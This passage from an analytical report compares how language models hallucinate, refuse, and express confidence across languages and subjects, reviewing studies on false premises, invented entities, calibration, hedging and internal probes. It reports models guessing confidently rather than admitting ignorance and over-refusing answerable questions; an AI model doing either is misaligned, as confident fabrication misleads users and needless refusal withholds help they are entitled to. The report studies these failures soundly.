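A model can therefore raise its index by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43 on the Jackson and colleagues leaderboard. It gave wrong answers to 67 − 43 = 24% of the questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it did not answer correctly, was about 73%. GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44, but its accuracy was at most 65%, so its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. Although their indexes were almost the same, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer a larger share of the questions it did not get right.

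Jackson and colleagues publish only the index for individual domains. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the natural sciences. Grok 4 could have led in health by answering more questions correctly, even if it also guessed more than Claude 4.1 Opus. A model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 64% would have an index of 18, while one with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48% would have an index of 5.

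The domain chart also rescales the scores within each domain, so that the best model appears in green and the worst in red. It shows which model is best at law, but not whether models in general are less reliable in law than in health. The leaderboard presents programming languages the same way, although they would make a good test of thin documentation because programmers have written far more about some than others. Outside researchers can't easily make these comparisons themselves, because the company has released only 600 of the questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these are too few for reliable results by domain.

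Even full results by domain would reveal little about thinly documented fields, because Jackson and colleagues chose economically important domains and drew the questions from authoritative publications, many of them from English-speaking countries. All the questions are in English.

The differences between models are easier to interpret, and they show that a lack of knowledge need not lead to guessing. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Ministral 3B, also very small, almost never declined in the biomedical test. More knowledge does not guarantee more honesty either. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had wider factual knowledge but was no more likely than before to admit uncertainty. These results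 fit the explanation based on training and scoring better than the one based on scarcity.

### False premises in eight languages

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, and an honest answer must point that out. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has no correct answer, because OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao and colleagues put the same false-premise questions to two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in eight languages. GPT-4o translated the questions from English, and linguists checked the translations. In a second run, the researchers added a hint that the question might have a false premise.

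| Questions handled correctly | 7B | 7B with hint | 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 36.1% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Indonesian | 22.4% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 72.8% |
| Malay | 19.0% | 37.4% | 55.8% | 73.5% |
| Thai | 19.7% | 32.7% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
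| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The percentages imply a total of 147 questions. Without the hint, the larger model handled 86 correctly in English, 49 in Khmer and 46 in Lao. The smaller model handled 45 correctly in English, 12 in Khmer and 1 in Lao.

The larger model's performance falls sharply only in Khmer and Lao. It does about as well in Vietnamese and Indonesian as in English, although English has far more training text, and it scores only slightly lower in Malay and Thai.

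A low score does not necessarily mean that the model was unwilling to object. The model may not have known that the premise was false, may have misread the question, or may have been unable to write a coherent reply in Lao. It may also have had the relevant information but answered as if the premise were true.

The hint helps distinguish these causes. If a model could object in Vietnamese but usually goes along with the question, a hint should bring its score closer to the English one. But if it fails to understand half the questions in Lao, or to recall the facts behind them, the hint can help only with the other half, and the Lao score should stay at about half the English score.

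The hint closed most or all of the gap with English in some languages and little or none of it in others. For the smaller model, it raised the Vietnamese score from 64% of the English score to 107%, the Malay score from 62% to 90% and the Indonesian score from 73% to 92%, but the Khmer score only from 27% to 28%. For the larger model, the Lao score was 53% of the English score with or without the hint, and the Khmer score rose only from 57% to 62%.

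The smaller model therefore seems to accept many false premises in Vietnamese, Malay and Indonesian that it could have challenged. This supports Xiao and colleagues' view that models underuse the information in their internal states. In Khmer and Lao, most of the deficit seems to come from failed comprehension or recall.

The hint may also have made the models object indiscriminately. The scores would not reveal this, because a model that objected to every question would score 100%. The full dataset pairs each false-premise question with a sound one, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", but Xiao and colleagues compared scores with and without hints only for the false-premise questions. If the hint made the model reject many sound questions in Vietnamese, its improvement in that language would be much less impressive.

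### When a model misunderstands the question

Language models can get many mathematics problems wrong because they don't understand the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) placed a correct English translation of each problem at the start of a model's reasoning. On the easiest problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 29.3% to 88.0% in Swahili and from 69.9% to 87.7% in Telugu. In English, where the addition only repeated the problem, accuracy changed little, from 96.5% to 95.2%. The model could evidently do most of the mathematics in the Swahili problems once it understood what they asked.

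Across ten languages and five models, Kang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between how well a model translated a language into English and how well it solved problems in that language. Translation scores suggest that the smaller Qwen2.5 model would struggle badly with Lao. In *SeaLLMs 3*, a report on a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested that model's predecessor, Qwen2-7B, on translation. It scored 50 out of 100 for English, 40 for Vietnamese and 36 for Thai, but only 19 for Khmer and 11 for Lao. These scores measure how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference version, so they are only roughly comparable between scripts. But a model that handles Lao this badly will often fail to notice that a question names the wrong company.

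The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a false-premise question also requires the model to recall a fact. An English translation might help the model both understand the question and recall that fact. Adding translations to the Lao questions would show how much of the deficit the translations could remove, but not how much of the improvement came from comprehension and how much from recall.

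A model that misunderstands a question could still say so. In one of Kang and colleagues' Swahili examples, Qwen3-4B's reasoning includes a remark that the problem is confusing, but the model then ignores the condition that one orange is bad and gives a wrong answer. To the user, this is as much a guess as an invented date. But teaching the model more Swahili might prevent it, whereas teaching it to admit ignorance about facts might not.

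### Questions about things that do not exist

If a model is asked where a person invented by researchers was born, any birthplace it gives is a guess, as long as it understood the question. Zhang and colleagues used questions of this kind in a test called SeaRefuse, which covers English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian. In the version that linguists checked, each language has 100 ordinary questions and 100 about things that do not exist. Most of the questions in the second group were made by replacing a real name with an invented one.

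The score is F1, which combines three counts: questions about invented things that the model refuses to answer (right refusals), ordinary questions that it refuses to answer (wrong refusals), and questions about invented things that it answers (missed refusals).

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{right refusals}}{2 \times \text{right refusals} + \text{wrong refusals} + \text{missed refusals}}$$

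A model that refused all 200 questions would score 100 × 200/(200 + 100), or about 67, so a score of 60 is not impressive. A score near zero means that the model almost never refused when it should have.

| F1 on SeaRefuse | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 35.4 | 52.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 52.0 | 29.9 | 12.1 | 30.2 | 35.5 |
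| Qwen2 7B | 58.5 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 68.5 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 89.7 |

Llama 3 shows the largest difference between languages. To score 73.2 in English, it must have refused at least 58 of the 100 questions about invented things, even if it made no wrong refusals, so its guessing rate on them was at most 42%. In Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai, its count of correct refusals was zero, which implies a guessing rate of 100%.

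A shortage of training text can't explain this, because Chinese is a high-resource language. The ranking of languages also differs between models. GLM-4 did best in Chinese, while Qwen2 did worst in Chinese and slightly better in the three Southeast Asian languages than in English. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause. SeaLLMs 3, whose developers had trained it to refuse questions about nonexistent things, scored higher in all four Asian languages than in English.

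The count may also have missed some refusals. Zhang and colleagues searched the responses for set phrases that linguists had listed for each language, rather than having people read them. If Llama 3 replied to a Chinese question in English, saying it had found no information about the person, a list of Chinese phrases would not have caught the refusal.

A test of harmful requests in the same study offers a partial check. Zhang and colleagues translated the responses into English and had GPT-4o check whether they were safe, so the language of the reply mattered less. GPT-4o judged 88% of Llama 3's English responses safe, compared with 77% in Chinese, 71% in Thai and 70% in Vietnamese. So Llama 3 still avoided many harmful answers in the three languages in which it apparently never admitted ignorance. Either what it had learned about harmful requests transferred better to other languages, or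 the phrase lists missed many admissions of ignorance.

All six models in the safety test did worst in Javanese, which has the least text of the five languages tested. Llama 3's share of safe responses fell to 26%. This suggests that behaviours learned in post-training can weaken in low-resource languages, although refusing to help with a crime is different from saying "I don't know" when asked for a date.

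SeaRefuse has another weakness for comparing languages. It treats every ordinary question as one the model can answer, so it penalises the model for honestly refusing those it can't. Suppose a model refuses 80 of the 100 questions about invented things in both English and Thai. If it also refuses 10 ordinary questions in English, it scores 84. If it knows less in Thai and honestly refuses 40 ordinary questions, it scores 73, even though it guesses on 20% of the questions about invented things in both languages. The questions also differ between languages, so the invented names may be easier to recognise as invented in some languages than in others.

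### Whether models decline more where they know less

A model could also decline more readily in languages in which it knows little. Training that penalizes wrong answers might teach it to do this. It would still answer fewer questions correctly in Lao than in English, but in a larger share of its failures it would say that it doesn't know.

Claude Mythos Preview may guess less often on tests where it knows less. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it answered 60.1% of the questions correctly on 100Q-Hard, a test apparently in English, and was unsure about 12.9%. If the other 27.0% were wrong answers, it guessed on 27.0/39.9, or 68%, of the questions it could not answer correctly. The corresponding rate was only 18% on the ECLeKTic questions in 12 languages, where it knew much less.

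Something other than language may explain the result. The ECLeKTic questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, so many of them concern obscure subjects. A model might more easily recognise that it lacks information about a village festival than that its date for a famous scientist's death is slightly wrong. The instructions may also have differed between the two tests. Asking the same questions with the same instructions in English and other languages would remove both problems.

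Over-refusal could also have lowered the ECLeKTic rate. If the model could have answered some of the questions it was unsure about, its true guessing rate was above 18%.

Developers often report accuracy scores in many languages, but these scores do not establish whether a model admits ignorance less often in some languages than in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the quality of the model's output varies by language. Its capabilities chapter covers three multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE. All three use multiple-choice questions, so the scores do not show whether the model would have admitted ignorance if given the option.

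## Whether confidence is equally reliable across languages and subjects

A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low needs that confidence to be equally reliable in every language and subject. With the same 70% cutoff in every language, a model that was overconfident in Swahili would guess more often in Swahili than in English. If it were underconfident in Swahili, it would decline more questions that it could have answered.

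### How researchers score confidence

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Larger groups count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{answers in group}}{\text{all answers}} \times |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}|$$

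Suppose a model gives ten answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 6 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points | 8 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 4 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 18%. Average confidence (70%) exceeds accuracy (60%) by only 10 points because underconfidence in the third group partly offsets overconfidence in the first two. ECE counts both as errors, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

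ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure that with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers above make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 62.5%. A model that assigned 60% confidence to all ten answers would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC would be 50%, no better than chance, and it could not use its confidence to decide which questions to decline.

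### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer. They can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If a model gives the same date in eight of ten attempts, its confidence in that date is 80%. This method assigns high confidence to a wrong answer when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words.

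Methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher than confidence based on token probabilities for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers to short open questions. With Qwen3-8B, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in Spanish, Russian and Japanese, with AUROCs of 79% to 81%. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 75% in Spanish to 67% in Japanese. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave the lowest expected calibration error in Japanese, at 13%. But the model answered only 12% of the Japanese questions correctly, so assigning zero confidence to every answer would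 have done about as well. In Spanish, asking the model whether its answer was true usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

### Multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages

Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that question-answering models were generally less well calibrated outside English. A 2024 study, MlingConf, also found large differences between languages, but it covered only five and relied on machine translation.

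Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Beyond the Final Layer*. They tested eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMMLU covers school and professional subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele covers reading comprehension in 122. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

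On MMMLU, seven of the eight model families had a lower ECE in English than their average for other languages. The exception, Olmo3, was badly calibrated both in English and in the other languages. All eight had a higher AUROC in English. The table below shows the results for Qwen2.5 by language group. The last row, calculated from the published scores, leaves out Yoruba.

| Qwen2.5 on MMMLU | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
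|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high-resource languages | 54.9% | 16.7% | 77.6% |
| Six low-resource languages | 35.1% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| The same without Yoruba | 41.7% | 23.1% | 67.8% |

In Yoruba, Qwen2.5 answered 2% of the questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. Without Yoruba, the gap in expected calibration error shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the low-resource group still does worse on every measure. The group includes Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, which have far more text than Lao or Khmer.

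Lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. Qwen2.5 was about equally accurate in Japanese (33.1%) and Swahili (32.3%), yet it had an ECE of 7% and an AUROC of 80% in Japanese, compared with 30% and 60% in Swahili. The Japanese result may be unusual, because the model did much better in Korean and may have had trouble with the answer format in Japanese. But its AUROC was also higher in Hindi and Bengali than in Swahili, with similar accuracy.

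A model with a low ECE can still rank its answers poorly. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had almost the same ECE in English (12%) as in other languages (14%), but its AUROC was 9 points lower outside English. LLaMA3's ECE on the Lao reading questions was only 2%, lower than its 4% in English, but its AUROC was 60%, compared with 88% in English. It answered 32.5% of the Lao questions correctly, and its average confidence must have been within about two points of that. Its confidence correctly reflected that it was doing little better than chance, but only weakly indicated which answers were right.

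### Open questions, where confidence hardly changes

Unlike multiple-choice tests, requests for a source offer no list of options, so Zhou and colleagues also tested LLaMA3 on open questions in seven languages. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE), so accuracy plus the ECE is an upper limit for average confidence. The limit equals the average if the model is overconfident in every group of answers.

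| LLaMA3, token probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit for average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0% | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| German | 43.0% | 23.4% | 66.4% |
| Russian | 26.4% | 39.8% | 66.2% |
| Thai | 24.0% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Japanese | 18.4% | 45.3% | 63.7% |

Accuracy falls by almost two thirds from English to Japanese, while the limit on confidence stays between 64% and 69%, so the higher ECE here probably reflects lower accuracy with almost unchanged confidence. The same calculation gives limits of 84% to 87% for mathematics problems in eight languages, although accuracy ranged from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali. Stated confidence on the open questions varied only a little more, with limits of 71% to 79%.

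Confidence that stays the same across languages is a serious problem when a model uses it to decide whether to answer. The model would probably decline about as many questions in Japanese as in English, even though it gets far more of them wrong in Japanese.

The scoring may exaggerate the differences, because the software searched the model's text for a listed answer and could reject a valid Japanese spelling. But Kyriakou and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, found a similar fall in accuracy for the same model, from 38% in English to 14% in Japanese.

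On multiple-choice questions outside English, LLaMA3 was instead underconfident, with an average confidence of about 34% and an accuracy of 41%. The difference may arise because an open answer has several tokens, and the later ones are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Once a model has written a surname, the rest of the name may have a high probability even if it is the wrong person. A fabricated reference has many such tokens, so token probabilities could make it look more reliable than it is.

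### Reading confidence before the last layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally computes token probabilities only from the output of the last one. Zhou and colleagues applied the same computation to the output of every earlier layer, and recorded the probability of the model's final answer at each layer. LLaMA3's confidence in English was best calibrated at the last of its 32 layers, but in many other languages calibration was best at around layer 24 or later, then worsened towards the end.

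Zhou and colleagues attribute the less reliable confidence in other languages to training that is mostly in English. Earlier research suggests that a model's middle layers represent meaning in similar ways across languages, and that its last layers turn that meaning into words. If English dominates the training of those last layers, the model's confidence may be less reliable in other languages. The results fit this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues did not retrain a model to test it.

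They then averaged the confidence from the layers that worked best in each language, using separate questions to choose the layers.

| Average over the MMMLU languages | ECE, last layer | ECE, chosen layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 22.4% | 6.0% | 64.1% | 72.9% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 23.5% | 6.1% | 65.2% | 79.4% |
| Aya 8B | 24.4% | 11.4% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

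LLaMA3's earlier layers also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than its last layer did, so they held information about correctness that the last layer's probabilities reflected less well. Aya, a multilingual model, became less overconfident, but its ranking did not improve, so the method would not help it choose which questions to decline.

Choosing the layers required 1,000 questions with known answers in each language, although 500 led to nearly the same choice. That many questions may be hard to obtain in a language with few digital resources. The method also requires the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide.

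### Why one cut-off fails

Suppose a developer has a model answer whenever its confidence is at least 70%. Of 1,000 English answers with exactly 70% confidence, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. In another language, only 400 of 1,000 answers with the same confidence are right, so the same rule produces 600 errors, twice as many as in English.

If the penalty for wrong answers set the break-even point at 70% accuracy, the English answers would score zero on average. The answers in the other language would average −1, so the model should have declined to give any of them.

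A higher cut-off in the second language helps only if more confident answers are more often right. If answers with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a 90% cut-off would solve the problem. But if 40% of answers are right at every level of confidence, no cut-off will reduce the error rate.

An underconfident model has the opposite problem of withholding right answers. On MMMLU, LLaMA3's confidence was below 50% for 26% of its right answers in English and 79% of its right answers in other languages, so a 50% cut-off would suppress all of these. Users would see many admissions of ignorance in the other languages, but in a large share of those cases the model's answer would have been right.

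A single correction for all languages may not help either. Zhou and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. It reduced Aya's average ECE from 24% to 15% but left LLaMA3's slightly worse, at 23%.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, studied a similar decision, in which a small model either answers a question itself or passes it to a larger one. They tested three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu on reading comprehension, topic classification, and knowledge and reasoning. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the small model's two most likely options. They then pooled the questions from all four languages and passed the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

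On average, the small models passed on 44% of the English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages. Across models and tasks, English had the lowest share in five of nine comparisons and Bangla in three, and the gap between the highest and lowest languages ranged from 3 to 30 points. Some of these differences are appropriate, since the small models made more mistakes outside English. Still, the same cut-off can produce very different refusal rates in different languages, with no consistent advantage for English.

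The type of task mattered more. Low confidence identified errors that the larger model could correct, with an average AUROC of 71% in topic classification and 61% in reading comprehension, but only 51% in the test of knowledge and reasoning. This measure is stricter than detecting errors, because the larger model also has to get the answer right. But on the knowledge questions, confidence was a weak guide to errors too. The small Llama got 86% wrong among the fifth of questions on which it was most confident, about the same as its overall error rate of 85%. For the small Qwen3, the rates were 63% and 79%, so its confidence was somewhat more informative. All the small models had under two billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

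### Confidence in thinly documented subjects

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) compares subjects, whereas the multilingual tests mostly use the same questions in every language. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, each received a list of items a user had chosen and had to recommend ten more and rate their confidence. The items came from catalogues of films, local businesses and toys. The task resembles a request for references, since the model has to produce a list of titles from memory.

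Only 0.6% to 2.7% of the recommended films were missing from the catalogue, compared with 12% to 39% of the businesses and 49% to 61% of the toys. Each model's average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% on every catalogue, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. For users whose next purchase was a less popular toy, the share of Mistral's recommendations that matched the catalogue fell from 52% to 28%, while its confidence barely changed. Its expected calibration error rose from 34% to 59%.

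Discarding the least confident recommendations hardly helped. Across 48 tests of different cut-offs, it reduced the share of missing titles by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 tests it made the list worse.

These figures don't measure invention alone, because a real toy missing from the catalogue counts as an error. They also depend heavily on the matching method. In a sample of toys, a human checker found 49% in the catalogue, while a common matching rule accepted 94%. Ravikumar therefore used a language model as the checker, after comparing its decisions with 201 human ones. The request for confidence was also vague, and Ravikumar suggests that the models rated how good a recommendation was rather than whether the item existed. A user who wants to know whether a reference is real should probably ask that directly.

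#### Famous wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why confidence can stay high when a model lacks a fact. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named a person or place more popular than the right one. Others named something that often appeared in the same documents as the subject of the question, such as a film's producer instead of its director.

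Confidence in a wrong answer also tended to be higher when that answer often appeared alongside the subject. For ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but close to zero for basketball players, who seldom appear in the same documents as their birthplaces. ChatGPT was least accurate on basketball players, and its wrong answers repeatedly named the same well-known cities.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Average confidence was between 54% and 59% whether the models chose an obscure or a famous name, but accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. When the right option was "None of the above", the models chose it only 11% of the time.

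A model that names a famous scholar in place of an obscure one may do so with high confidence, so thinly documented fields close to well-known ones are especially risky. Ni and colleagues reduced average expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 36% to 5% by adjusting confidence for popularity. The adjustment relied on outside counts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which are sparse for such fields.

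#### Comparing broad subjects

Comparisons between broad subjects are less useful. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested four models on trivia and found that confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four. Those subjects have an enormous literature, so the ranking doesn't follow the amount of documentation. The ranking also depended on how answers were marked, since geography came last for one model before the researchers corrected the labels.

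*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 leading models on 1,500 questions in six groups of subjects. The researchers split the data in half to check whether each model had the same strong and weak subjects in both halves. The median correlation between the halves was only 0.16, so showing that a particular model is overconfident about law, for example, would take many more questions.

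Corrections may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) found that even among answers with 90% to 100% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied by topic. It recommends calibrating a model on data representative of the subject people will use it for. Training has a similar limit. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) found that trained confidence followed accuracy near the training data, but elsewhere it followed only how consistent the model's answers were.

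### Hedging phrases and how readers take them

Most users see a model's confidence in phrases such as "I think" or "it is definitely", not as a score. The use and effect of these phrases vary between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied this variation across English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, with examples that prompted them to express certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and software trained on their ratings classified the Llama phrases. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. These differences broadly match how people speak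 those languages, so a researcher who counted every "I think" as an admission of ignorance would overestimate the model's honesty in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions and the opening words of a model's reply, half in English and half in the other language. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

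| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded replies that participants relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

When GPT-4o uses a strong phrase, readers would rely on a wrong answer an estimated 1.6 or so times as often in Japanese as in English. Participants also relied on weakly worded answers more in Japanese, so the model's more frequent hedging in Japanese reduced reliance less than an English speaker might expect.

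Lower accuracy explains most of the difference in the first row. GPT-4o got 19% of all English questions wrong and 22% to 24% in the other three languages. In each language, its strongly worded answers were wrong 7 to 8 percentage points less often than its answers overall, so strong wording was about equally informative in all four. Strong wording was almost uninformative for the smaller Llama model, whose strongly worded answers were wrong 63% of the time in French, 77% in German and 70% in Japanese, within about a point of its overall error rates.

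The participants were all advanced speakers of both languages. The questions dealt with unfamiliar facts, and people who know a subject might rely on the model less. The study covers only high-resource languages, so it doesn't show how readers of Lao or Khmer would interpret a hedge. Participants relied even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on strongly worded ones. References usually come without any such expression, so a reader may take a fabricated one as certain.

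## Whether a model registers its ignorance alike in every language

If a model guesses more in Lao than in English because it expresses its ignorance less readily in Lao, its internal state must contain a sign of that ignorance that doesn't show in its answers. Researchers look for such signs with probes. The main study to do so in very low-resource languages is *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. Its probes worked well even in Khmer and Lao, though it is less clear what they detected.

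### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two labels, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Training the probe means finding weights that give the right labels.

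The labels here were "true premise" and "false premise". Annotators rewrote each question in an existing collection to make a false premise true or a true one false, giving 600 pairs in each of eight languages. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and language, then tested it on all eight languages, so probes trained only on English were also tested on Khmer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, probes transferred worst between languages at layer 3 and best at layer 19. In Llama 3.1, the best layers were nearer the middle. In both models, transfer worsened again in the final layers. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that confidence outside English was often better calibrated before the last layer.

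Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English questions to 79% on Khmer ones (chance is 50%). The probes trained on each of the other languages also did worst on Khmer, while the Khmer probe did almost as well on other languages as on its own. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features that matter in Khmer are also present in high-resource languages, but that the reverse is not true. A simpler explanation is that the model processes Khmer less well, so its activations on Khmer text are noisier. Any probe would then do worse on Khmer, and a probe trained on Khmer would benefit from the clearer activations in other languages.

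Detecting a false premise also differs from detecting ignorance, because a model has to know something about ChatGPT to notice that Google did not release it. Questions about invented people and places are closer to questions about a missing source. On those, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B were right 93% to 97% of the time in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian.

### Aligning the languages

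A probe can fail in a new language even if the model's activations contain the information, because those activations lie in a different place. Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections that don't require retraining the model.

Suppose that each question has only two activations, and that an English probe labels a premise false when the second number is below zero.

| | True premise | False premise | English probe |
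|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | Both right |
| Language A | (5, 5) | (5, 3) | Calls both true |
| Language A after mean shifting | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | Both right |
| Language B | (7, 4) | (3, 4) | Calls both true |
| Language B after mean shifting | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | Cannot separate them |
| Language B after linear projection | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | Both right |

*Mean shifting* moves all the points of a language by the same amount, so that their average matches the English average. The average is (1, 0) in English and (5, 4) in language A, so the correction subtracts 4 from both numbers of each point in language A. This works because the two kinds of question differ in the same direction in English and language A. In language B they differ in the first number instead of the second, and a shift cannot change the direction in which they differ.

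*Linear projection* can also rotate and stretch the points. It uses the same questions in both languages to find the matrix *W* that brings the translated activations as close as possible to the English ones:

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \lVert X_{\text{English}} - X_{\text{other}}\,W \rVert^2$$

For language B, the solution maps a point (*x*, *y*) to (*y*/4, *x* − 5*y*/4), so (7, 4) becomes (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes (1, −2). The English probe can then be applied to new questions in language B.

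Mean shifting helped most in the early layers. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised average accuracy from 53% to 76% at layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. Averages from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked nearly as well as averages from translated ones, which matters for languages with few translations. Linear projection needs translations, though a few hundred were enough. It nearly closed the remaining gap between a probe's accuracy in its own language and in others. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, a Thai probe gave the best result for Lao (86.6%) and a Malay probe gave the best for Khmer (88.2%), so both did better than the probes trained on those languages.

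### Why the hint helped in Vietnamese but not in Lao

The models' answers were far less accurate than the probes. In Khmer, the English probe was right on 79% of questions. If half of those questions had false premises, the probe detected at least 58% of the false premises, even if all its errors were ones it missed. Qwen2.5-7B itself objected to only 8% of false premises in Khmer. The 58% and 8% figures come from different selections of questions, but the gap is very large.

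The hint that a premise might be false more than doubled the 7B model's score in Vietnamese but left it close to zero in Lao. If the model had not understood the Lao questions or had lacked the facts, the probes should have failed in Lao too. But the 14B model's probe was 86.6% accurate there, so it must have detected at least 73% of the false premises.

These results could both hold if the model registers the false premise but cannot write an objection in Lao, with or without a hint. Its ignorance would then go unexpressed, as the explanation requires, but because of poor Lao rather than a reluctance to object. Alternatively, the probe may pick up clues in the wording of the question that reveal little about what the model knows. Letting the model answer the Lao questions in English would help to decide between these possibilities. If it objected much more often, the problem would be in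 writing Lao.

### Whether the probes read the wording

Pairing the questions gives each topic both labels, so a probe cannot easily succeed by recognising the topic, but the questions can still differ in style. The instructions to annotators count "How old is Leonardo DiCaprio's second kid?" as a false-premise question, but not "How many children does Leonardo DiCaprio have?", because the answer to that can be zero. A false-premise question therefore often contains an extra detail, which remains after translation. A probe that relied on this detail would transfer between languages without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

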